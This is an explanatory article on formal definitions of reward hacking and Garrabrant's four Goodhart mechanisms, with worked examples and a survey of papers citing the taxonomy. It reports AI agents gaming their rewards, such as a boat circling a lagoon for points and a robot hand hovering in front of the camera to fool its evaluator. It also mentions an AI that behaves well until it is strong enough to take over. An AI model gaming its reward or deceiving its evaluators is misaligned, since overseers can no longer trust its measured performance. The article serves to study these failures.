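# Formal Definitions of Reward Hacking and the Informal Categories of Goodhart's Law

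## What is reward hacking, and what must a formal definition settle?

Reward hacking is a failure in which a system optimises an imperfect stand-in for a goal and does badly on the goal itself. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act in ways that get it more reward. The reward is a number that the designers' software computes from what happens. The true reward function scores outcomes as the designers value them, and the proxy reward function is the one the agent optimises instead. An agent that scores badly on both has learned badly, which is not reward hacking.

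The pattern also appears outside the field. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. It also mentions an evolutionary search that was supposed to produce a circuit with its own oscillator, but produced one that picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers.

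At first, researchers described the failure mostly by collecting examples. In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four mechanisms in a post on the forum LessWrong, grouping them under Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics. In 2020, papers at machine-learning conferences began to define the failure mathematically, and Skalse and colleagues present their definition as the first formal definition of reward hacking. The mathematical definitions and the four mechanisms may not describe the same thing.

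### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

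The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The proxy reward here is the game's score. The true reward is something like "finish fast, ahead of the others", which nobody had written down as a function. Clark and Amodei say they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal. It presumably did for human players, since nearly all of them try to complete the course.

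Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from DeepMind, retell the story with a slightly different diagnosis. They treat the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way that makes the final objective easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is optimal unless it is "potential-based", which means roughly that each step earns the difference between a value attached to the new position and a value attached to the old one, so that going round in a loop gains nothing. The targets in the lagoon paid out on every lap. (In OpenAI's account the points were the game's own scoring system, and not an aid that the researchers had added.)

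Learning the proxy from human judgements instead of writing it by hand does not remove the problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the human evaluator believed it had succeeded.

### States, policies and occupancy

The formal papers use a standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return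 of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over the runs that the policy produces.

The boat race can be reduced to two states, Course and Lagoon. In each state, the boat can stay or cross to the other. It starts on the course, and γ is 0.9. The proxy gives 3 points for each step the boat stays on the course, 4 for each step it stays in the lagoon, and nothing for crossing. The true reward gives 1 point for each step the boat stays on the course and nothing otherwise. These numbers are invented, but the lagoon's points are set so that circling beats racing by 20 percent, as in the real case.

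A boat that always stays on the course collects 3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3 × 10 = 30 proxy points. A boat that crosses at once and then circles earns nothing on the first step and collects 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 × 9 = 36 proxy points, but its true return is zero.

There is a second way to get the same totals. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

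η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Skalse and colleagues use the same quantity and call it the discounted visit count. The expected return is then a weighted sum of occupancies, with the rewards as weights:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a), over all states s and actions a

For the two-state race, four policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Course, stay | Course, cross | Lagoon, stay | Lagoon, cross | Proxy return | True return |
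|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: always stay on the course | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Circle: cross once, then stay in the lagoon | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Shuttle: cross at every step | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift: on the course, stay with probability 10/11; in the lagoon, always stay | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 33 | 5 |

The circling boat's proxy return is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 4 × 9 + 0 × 0 = 36, as before. Each row of occupancies adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ).

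Theorists like to work with occupancies because expected return is linear in them. The drifting boat's occupancies are exactly halfway between those of racing and circling, so both of its returns are halfway too. Expected return is not linear in the action probabilities. A boat that tosses a fair coin at every step on the course, and stays in the lagoon once it gets there, leaves the race almost at once, so its returns are not halfway. Its proxy return is about 35.5 and its true return is about 0.9.

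Occupancies depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so one can hold them fixed while changing the reward function. Karwowski and colleagues note that the occupancy measures of all the policies in a finite MDP form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies, those that never randomise. A reward function gives a direction in that space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction while staying inside the polytope.

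### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an adviser to the Bank of England. His 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), examines the approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks at the time wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they used a monetary aggregate (a measure of how much money is in the economy) as an intermediate target. They chose the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income in the past.

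By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account, reposted on a central-banking blog, says the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The same account describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

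The shorter, popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities. The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) traced the wording and notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart's sentence is about a correlation that disappears, and Strathern's is about a measure that stops being informative. Neither quite describes reward hacking, because either could happen without changing how well the underlying goal is met. Karwowski and colleagues read the law as a stronger claim, that optimising the proxy improves the true objective until the correlation breaks down, after which further optimisation makes it worse. This predicts the shape of a curve, which Goodhart's original statement about monetary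 policy does not.

Goodhart's original case involves people who react. An encyclopaedia entry that McIntyre quotes attributes the breakdown to how easily financial institutions can "devise new types of financial assets". Goodhart makes the related point that people controlled by a policy change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities may change theirs too so that they can claim success. Nothing in the lagoon reacted in this way. The targets reappeared in a fixed pattern, and only the agent in training was optimising anything.

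### Hacking, gaming and tampering

The terminology varies, and the paper by Skalse and colleagues even circulates under two titles. It is also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, but the version in the NeurIPS proceedings is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Later authors cite it under either title, so a reader could easily mistake it for two papers.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer the term "specification gaming", which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward function. A simulated robot that exploited a flaw in the simulated physics to hook its legs together and slide along the ground therefore counts as specification gaming, even if nothing was wrong with the reward for moving forward.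 They admit that there is no objective way to separate an undesirable trick from a welcome surprise such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol.

Recent papers disagree on how reward hacking relates to specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms and divides the phenomenon into flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment. In a single section, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking and then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking.

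"Reward gaming" also has a narrower sense. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues used it for inappropriately high reward that an agent obtains without tampering. Tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward signal, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the reward. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if the state records tampering's effects. They count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues use "reward gaming" broadly, for any unintended way of increasing reward, and reserve "Goodharting" for cases where the true return first rises and then falls.

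### What a definition has to fix

The table above gives both returns for each policy, but these returns are not enough to decide mathematically whether the boat hacked its reward.

First, the statement could be about either the two reward functions alone or an optimisation run. Circling earns a higher score than racing but a lower true reward, so the score is a dangerous proxy whether or not any agent ever discovers the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards that disagree in this way hackable. If the statement is about an optimisation run, the agent's learning history matters too. One agent might head for the lagoon from the start, while another might learn to race properly and find the lagoon later. Both finish with the same policy, but only the second agent's true return rises and then falls. OpenAI's post describes the agent's final behaviour but gives no learning curve,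 so we can't tell whether the field's favourite example meets a definition that requires this rise and fall.

Or the statement could be about the final policy, and then the verdict depends on how good the optimiser is. A weak training algorithm that never found the lagoon would pass, even with the same faulty score. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss. Skalse and colleagues cite a case from 2021 in which better optimisation of a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, produced a cartwheeling gait so far beyond earlier performance that it broke the simulator.

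A definition must also specify what bad performance is measured against. The drifting boat's true return of 5 is half of what racing achieves but well above what shuttling to and fro achieves. A definition might compare a policy with the best one available, with an earlier stage of the same training run, or with a reference policy, meaning an existing, ordinary way of behaving. (OpenAI's comparison was with human players.) Ties need a rule too, because an agent that moves from shuttling to circling raises its proxy return from 0 to 36 while its true return stays at 0, and this could be classed as a failure or merely as wasted effort. Finally, a strict definition counts any loss, however small, while a tolerant one needs a threshold and therefore a common scale for two rewards that come in different units.

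Whether the score and the true reward conflict depends on which policies the definition compares. They agree completely on racing and shuttling, but conflict once circling is included. The definition could compare all policies, including those that randomise, or only deterministic policies, those that do well on the proxy, or those that a particular training method is likely to produce. A guarantee of safety is easier to establish for a narrower set, but it doesn't cover an agent that follows a policy outside that set.

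Finally, a formal definition must settle whether the cause of the failure matters. The sliding robot, the hand in front of the camera and the boat in the lagoon can all produce a high proxy return and a low true return, and so could an agent that had seized control of its own reward signal. A single definition that covers all these cases helps someone who only needs to know whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Someone who has to repair the system also needs to know the cause because, as *AI Finds A Way* observes, a flawed reward generally calls for a new reward, whereas a leaky environment calls for bug fixes or explicit constraints.

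Garrabrant's four categories differ by cause, and causes are hard to infer from returns. In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as a central question in formalising the law. Goodhart himself has worked on a version that brings back people's reactions. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a prediction rule that is fitted to clean training data and then applied to people who alter their own data at a known cost to themselves.

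## Which four mechanisms did the informal taxonomy distinguish?

Garrabrant starts his December 2017 post from Goodhart's sentence about statistical regularities and argues that it covers at least four mechanisms, which he calls regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart. In each, V is the true goal and U is a proxy that someone has seen to correlate with V and is now optimising. U and V can be any two quantities. The post has no states, policies or returns, and many of its examples are about people.

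*The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, an earlier post that Garrabrant later marked as deprecated, had only three mechanisms and lacked the causal one. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, had coined "Goodhart's curse" for the tendency of optimisation to select cases where a proxy overstates the goal.) Readers of the December post supplied a running example from basketball, which Garrabrant used in a short summary at the top.

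### Regressional Goodhart

In the model for regressional Goodhart, U equals V plus noise X. A point with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X, so V is predictably lower than U. In the basketball example, height helps, but the best player is only 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be as good.

The earlier post gives the simplest numerical case, in which V and X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose someone samples many points and picks one with U = 4. V and X have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the score on average, and the expected value of V is 2, which is 2 less than the proxy. The expected goal is U/2 at any score, so it keeps rising by half a point for every extra point of proxy.

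Selecting on the proxy also yields less of the goal than selecting on the goal directly. U has a variance of 2, so a score of 4 or more turns up about once in 430 draws. An equally rare value of V would be 2.83, but selecting on the proxy gives a V of 2.

Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. He advises still taking the option with the highest proxy value, and looking for proxies that correlate more tightly with the goal. For example, if the error had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, a proxy score of 4 would mean an expected goal value of 3.2.

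Someone who also wants an accurate forecast can correct for the gap, which here means halving the score. Or they can measure the chosen point again with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first one's. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back part of their data for testing. (A commenter pointed out that the trick fails if they then use the test scores to choose the best model, because that is selection all over again.)

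Taking the highest score works when the noise is normally distributed, but not for every kind of noise. Suppose V is as before but the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A score of 10 almost certainly means that V is 0, while a score of −8 almost certainly means that V is 2, so the lower score is the better choice.

### Causal Goodhart

Two quantities, U and V, can correlate because V causes U or because some third thing causes both. If someone raises U by a method that doesn't involve V, V doesn't change. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and starts practising basketball.

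He found it hard to think of better examples. He writes that people mostly avoid such naive mistakes, and that the examples he could think of, like eating caviar to become rich, sounded obnoxious. He had no good AI example either, since most AI systems at the time did not act in environments where the problem could arise, and he thought those that did could easily avoid it.

Causal Goodhart can be distinguished from the other three categories because it disappears when someone only selects cases where the proxy is already high, instead of raising the proxy. For example, someone looking for tall people can find them by picking the best basketball players out of a crowd, but practicing basketball won't make anyone taller.

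One remedy that follows from the test is to select rather than intervene. Choosing an algorithm by its score on some test inputs is safe in this respect, because the choice does not change how well the algorithm works. When intervention is unavoidable, Garrabrant suggests using statistical methods to infer the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before changing the proxy.

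### Extremal Goodhart

When a proxy takes an extreme value, the situation may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed its correlation with the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A basketball coach who extrapolated from ordinary players would have expected him to be superb. Because such cases are rare, even very bad outcomes in them can leave the overall correlation almost unchanged.

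Garrabrant's sampling example takes U and V to be correlated normal variables but removes every point outside a large circle, leaving only points with U² + V² < n. Someone samples k points and keeps the one with the highest U. As k grows, the chosen point at first improves on both measures. But U is highest where the circle meets the horizontal axis, at U = √n and V = 0 (the post mistakenly gives U = n). A large enough sample will contain a point close to this one, so the choice then depends on the circle's boundary rather than on the correlation.

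As an invented example, suppose that before the cut both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and that the circle has a radius of 5. The correlation predicts that V will be about 0.8 × U. At U = 3 the prediction is 2.4, and the circle allows values up to 4. At U = 4.5 the prediction is 3.6, but the circle allows at most 2.2, and at U = 4.9 it allows at most 1. The circle's limit drops below the prediction at about U = 3.9. Fewer than one draw in 50,000 lands beyond that point, so someone who had sampled a thousand points would have very little reason to expect the prediction to fail.

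*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an even simpler case. U is a whole number from 0 to 1000, with each value equally likely, and V equals U except when U is 1000, where V is 0. The correlation between them is about 0.994. The expected result of sampling with replacement and keeping the highest score is as follows.

| Points sampled | Expected goal value of the highest-scoring point |
|---|---|
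| 1 | 499 |
| 10 | 900 |
| 30 | 939 |
| 100 | 895 |
| 1,000 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

So more search helps up to about 30 points and then does harm. Karwowski and colleagues take Goodhart's law to predict this rise and fall, which never occurs in the normal regressional case.

The remedy is to aim for a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to unfamiliar cases. Garrabrant mentions regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions, and quantilization, which chooses at random from the best few percent of a trusted set of options instead of taking the best one. In the last example, a random choice among the ten highest numbers has an expected goal value of 895.5, whereas always taking the highest gets 0. If the proxy overstates the goal by c on average over the trusted set, the expected overstatement under quantilization is at most c/f, where f is the fraction of the set it chooses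 from. It reaches that bound when all the overstatement falls within that fraction. Here c is just under 1 and f is just under 1 percent, which gives a bound of 100. The actual gap is also exactly 100, since the ten numbers average 995.5.

Garrabrant distinguishes extremal from regressional Goodhart by going back to normally distributed variables without the circle, where only the regressional effect remains.

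Garrabrant's other example was sugar, which humans evolved to like when it was scarce and went with good nutrition, and which they now eat too much of. A commenter objected that applying a pattern outside the range of the data is an ordinary extrapolation mistake. Garrabrant answered that a mismatch between past data and present conditions belongs in the category only when the conditions differ because people optimising the proxy have made it large.

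### Adversarial Goodhart

The last category needs a second agent with its own goal, W. Since both parties draw on the same resources, more W means less V. If the agent knows that someone is selecting on U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W, and therefore with low V. For example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. In the earlier post, a company rewards programmers for lines of code, and an employee who would rather slack off writes a script to generate lines that do nothing.

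Garrabrant puts a much larger danger under the same heading. An AI system might do what people want while it is too weak to take over, and stop once it is strong enough. Good behaviour in training is the proxy, and the system's own aims are W.

Adversaries can also exploit extremal Goodhart. A selector who looks only at the highest scores is choosing among a few unusual cases, which are easier for an adversary to tamper with than all cases.

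He admits that the remedies here are weak. Keeping the proxy secret may work against employees but probably not against a superintelligent adversary. His other idea is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. If the search is for the fastest possible way to get to Mars, a plan that also builds a hostile machine would be slower than one that doesn't, so the search would reject it. He says this isn't a good plan but is the one he has, and that the passengers would still die from extremal Goodhart, because the fastest rocket accelerates harder than a human body can stand.

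### What the 2018 paper changed

Manheim and Garrabrant turned the post into a ten-page paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Garrabrant announced it in *New paper* (2018), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and credited David Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy in more detail. Manheim made a slightly stronger claim in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, writing that the two of them had "formalized and extended" Garrabrant's categories.

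The paper adds a general definition of a Goodhart effect, which the post lacked. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. The paper keeps the four names and uses nine short equations to give simple models of the categories, but it contains no theorems. For regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, as in Garrabrant's U = V + X.

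Extremal Goodhart now splits into two cases, model insufficiency and regime change. In model insufficiency, someone fits a simple relationship that is roughly right in the range they observed, but optimisation carries them into a range where the factors they left out dominate. If the true relation were V = U − U²/100, a straight line would fit fairly well up to U = 10, where V is 9, but would be badly wrong at U = 100, where V is 0. In regime change, the relationship follows one rule up to some threshold and another beyond it, as it does for the number 1000 in the sampling example. The difference matters in practice because a careful observer might notice a curve beginning to bend, but data from below a threshold may give no warning of what lies above it.

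The causal variants differ in where someone intervenes in the causal diagram, for example on the metric itself or on something that influences both the metric and the goal. Most of the paper's new material is on adversarial Goodhart, which it models with a regulator who picks the metric and an agent who has other aims. Sometimes the agent exploits a metric that the regulator was going to use anyway. In what the paper calls cobra effects, the regulator's incentive changes what the agent wants. The name comes from a story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

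In a follow-up post, Manheim disagreed with Garrabrant's view that AI systems could easily avoid causal errors. He argued that causal mistakes by AI systems that act in the world are a harder problem than people usually realize.

No peer-reviewed venue appears to have published the paper. It went through four versions as a preprint between March 2018 and February 2019. David Manheim's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed it only as a preprint in December 2025, although it gives journals for his 2019 paper on failures with several agents and his 2023 paper on building better metrics. The categories may still be right, but no referee seems to have tested them, and most of the criticism came from readers on the forum.

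### What the critics objected to

One of those readers raised three objections, first in a comment and later in a separate post. The reader argued that the adversarial category was too broad to be useful, that regressional Goodhart did not seem to be what the original law was about, and that some of the categories were statistical while the adversarial one was about agents.

The objection to regressional Goodhart is the strongest. If taller players are better on average, even among the very tallest, then selecting on height doesn't make this imperfect measure any worse. The critic offered a narrower definition that excludes regressional Goodhart by counting only failures that go beyond the error in any imperfect measure.

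Garrabrant and Manheim more or less conceded the historical point. Garrabrant had written that the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind the original law, and Manheim commented under the 2017 post that it was the only one of the four that Goodhart may have intended. They also acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match the law as Goodhart stated it. Manheim told the critic that the paper had drawn the connection to imperfect correlation more clearly.

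The normal case gives mixed evidence on whether regressional Goodhart fits the paper's own definition. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all points but only about 0.27 among points that score above 4, because those scores are close together while the noise is just as large. In that sense the relationship does collapse. But the rule that the goal is on average half the score holds equally well above and below 4. The critic had noticed the fall in correlation and dismissed it as a technicality. That seems right, since the fall comes from looking at a narrow range of scores and would appear even if nobody had optimised anything. The paper's abstract also describes the failure as optimisation carried to the point where more of it is "ineffective or harmful", whereas in the normal case each extra point of proxy still adds half a point of goal on average.

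The complaint about breadth was weaker, and the critic partly withdrew it, accepting adversarial Goodhart as a good category that needed subdividing. The critic suggested, for example, separating incentives whose best possible outcome is wrong from those that only push the wrong way at some point on the way there, like a tax rate that jumps at a certain income. Manheim replied that the paper had already described this category as needing more work, and that he had since done some of it. His main conclusion was that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

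If he is right, adversarial Goodhart is causal Goodhart with someone else intervening, rather than a separate fourth mechanism. The basketball player who lies about his height and the programmer with the script both raise the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. The label is still useful because the remedies differ. Studying the causal structure helps against an honest mistake, but an opponent who knows what the study found can look for another way to raise the proxy.

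This also bears on the objection about mixed vocabularies. The critic had made peace with the mixture and thought it was probably the best anyone could do, but observed that it makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive and cover everything. A later forum post, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, tries to do better by describing every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram and sorting the failures by the part of the diagram that the agent got wrong. That gives one vocabulary throughout. It fits regressional Goodhart awkwardly, though. Someone who knows the distributions in the normal case and halves every score has no mistaken belief about the diagram, and will still end up with 2 where direct selection on the goal would have got 2.83. (Formal work on the causal and adversarial mechanisms went in other directions.)

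### Do the categories exclude one another?

The four mechanisms are not cleanly separate, and neither Manheim nor Garrabrant claimed that they were. Garrabrant told a commenter that extremal Goodhart is not a special case of regressional Goodhart, but that the two cannot be completely separated "because regressional is always there". Manheim and Garrabrant write that the forms often occur together.

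*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes one reader's difficulty in applying the taxonomy even to a single case. The example uses agreement as a proxy for good reasoning, on the theory that people who reason and communicate well end up agreeing. The proxy can fail when powerful people get agreement because others give in to them. The reader classed this failure as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. It was hard to classify because a well-meaning manager might seek power simply because it seemed to make conversations go better, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

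The same author worried that regressional and extremal Goodhart might differ only in degree. For example, favouring people who share your background is regressional and becoming the dictator of a small country is extremal, but both get you agreement without good reasoning. The author proposed using the normal range of experience to separate the two, but admitted that this range is a fact about people, not mathematics. A commenter replied that the two must be mutually exclusive, because a proxy can't both fail immediately and keep working for a while.

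Garrabrant's circle is a counterexample to the commenter's claim. In a small sample, the point with the highest U is usually not the one with the highest V, which is regressional Goodhart, although V still improves as the sample grows. In a huge sample, the circle's boundary determines which point has the highest U, and V falls, which is extremal Goodhart. The regressional loss continues after the extremal loss begins, so both occur in the same search. They differ in whether more optimisation still helps, and that can change during the search.

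The boat in the lagoon also belongs in more than one category. It is causal Goodhart because the agent raised its score in a way that had nothing to do with racing. It is also extremal because the agent played in a way that human players hardly ever do, outside the range in which score and racing were correlated. The adversarial category fits less well, since Garrabrant's model has an agent that knows which proxy somebody else is using, and the boat agent had no information about what the researchers wanted.

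Even his test for causal Goodhart gives two answers here. If someone picks the highest-scoring games that people have played, they will probably find good racing, so the failure disappears and counts as causal. If they pick the highest-scoring run out of everything the boat could do, they may well find it circling in the lagoon, and the failure remains.

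## How did the formal papers cite the taxonomy, and what did they build on instead?

Most papers that define reward hacking mathematically mention the taxonomy only in passing, so they didn't need to assign the boat to one of its categories. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper, usually among related work, and leave out Garrabrant's forum post.

### Who cites what

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; dated to NeurIPS 2020 in later papers) studies a designer whose proxy leaves out some of what the designer cares about. Its only sentence on the taxonomy credits Manheim and Garrabrant with four mechanisms of overoptimisation but doesn't name them. Skalse and colleagues also mention the four mechanisms in one sentence without naming them. Near the end, they cite Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper again, beside Goodhart's 1975 paper, but only as a reference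 for Goodhart's law. Karwowski and colleagues mention Manheim and Garrabrant in a single clause, as an example of later work that elaborated on the law.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with an existing policy. It cites the taxonomy as one of six grouped references to theoretical models that treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law. Another of the six is Goodhart's own essay on British monetary policy, which contains no model of reward hacking, so readers can infer little about a work's contribution from its inclusion in the group.

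The exception is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which discusses its language model experiments under all four headings.

| Paper (preprint version) | Forum post cited? | 2018 taxonomy paper cited? | Where | Do the categories do any work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | No | Yes | One sentence of related work | No |
| Skalse and colleagues | No | Yes | One sentence of related work and a passing citation in the discussion | No |
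| Gao and colleagues | No | Yes | A part of the discussion with four headings, and twice in related work | Yes, in interpreting the results |
| Karwowski and colleagues | No | Yes | One clause of related work | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No | Yes | One of six references in a single citation | No |

Some of these papers date the taxonomy to 2018 and others to 2019, but they mean the same preprint.

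The column of noes for the forum post is less significant than it looks, because anyone citing the four categories would naturally pick the paper, which covers all of them in more detail. These researchers also didn't refuse to cite forums. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2019 post by Paul Christiano on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, about whether a reward function should specify a narrow task or encode broad human values. They needed that distinction to argue that a reward for a narrow task will be a hackable stand-in for broad values.

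Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, motivate and set up their model without mentioning the taxonomy or Goodhart's law. Yet their main claim is close to extremal Goodhart. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

### The paper that used all four headings

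Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model's answers against the reward model's scores. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called its score the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

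For regressional Goodhart they start from the same model as Garrabrant, in which the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. They prove that if X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward at a proxy score of x is

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When both means are 0 and both variances are 1, the formula halves the score, as Garrabrant did. It also holds approximately for noise of other shapes if the noise always stays close to its mean, so it doesn't cover the earlier case where the noise was +10 or −10.

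By this formula, the gold reward can only rise as the proxy score rises. In the experiments it eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They attribute only the steady part of the gap between the two scores to regressional Goodhart, since that part would exist even if the gold reward never fell.

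Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the fall. As training changes the language model, it produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to favour length and keep favouring it long after extra length stops helping. They had seen very long answers like this in other experiments. But they had also named badly behaved noise as a possible explanation, and they didn't run an experiment to distinguish between the two.

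They treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better. They write that this would look similar to regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

That blurs Garrabrant's distinction between selecting cases and changing them, since his causal failures disappear when someone only selects. The experiments included both. Best-of-n sampling takes n answers from an unchanged language model and selects the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its informativeness and its padding, which are independent normal variables with the same variance. An answer selected because it is 4 units longer than average will be, on average,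 only 2 units more informative, which is the regressional loss again. If the model instead learns to add 4 units of padding, its answers become longer but no more informative.

The taxonomy predicts a loss under reinforcement learning that best-of-n sampling should avoid. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods, though not to test this prediction. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning had the lower gold reward early on, which fits the prediction, but it later reached a higher peak, which doesn't obviously fit. The two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence for or against the prediction.

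In their definition, adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect to see this because they judged the language models they trained, versions of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, to be too weak. They warn that the trends they measured may break down once systems are capable enough. For that possibility they cite a 2019 paper that Garrabrant co-wrote, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

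Developers can collect fresh human judgements during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that this recovers some of the loss they attribute to extremal Goodhart, but none of the loss they attribute to regressional Goodhart. The amount recovered grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, assuming that each new reward model goes wrong at the same rate as the one before. The calculation doesn't depend on the category names, though they do suggest why the two losses behave differently. New data can cover answers that used to be unfamiliar, but the new reward model will make errors of its own.

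Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by testing which ones fitted the data, and only then offered the taxonomy's categories as an interpretation of the terms. They did not measure the four effects separately, and their setup may not have allowed it.

### Incomplete contracts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell took their main idea from the economics of incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every situation. Economists have long studied why most contracts are incomplete. People make mistakes when writing them, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every clause costs too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see the same problems in AI, where designers make mistakes, some of what they value is hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. The economic works they cite on contracts date from 1975 to 1980. Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already made the comparison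 in a 2019 paper with Gillian Hadfield on incomplete contracting and AI alignment.

They also borrow the principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose aims may differ. Here the designer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. They note that small changes to a human agent's incentives often lead to surprising and counterproductive behaviour, citing Steven Kerr's 1975 management journal article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*.

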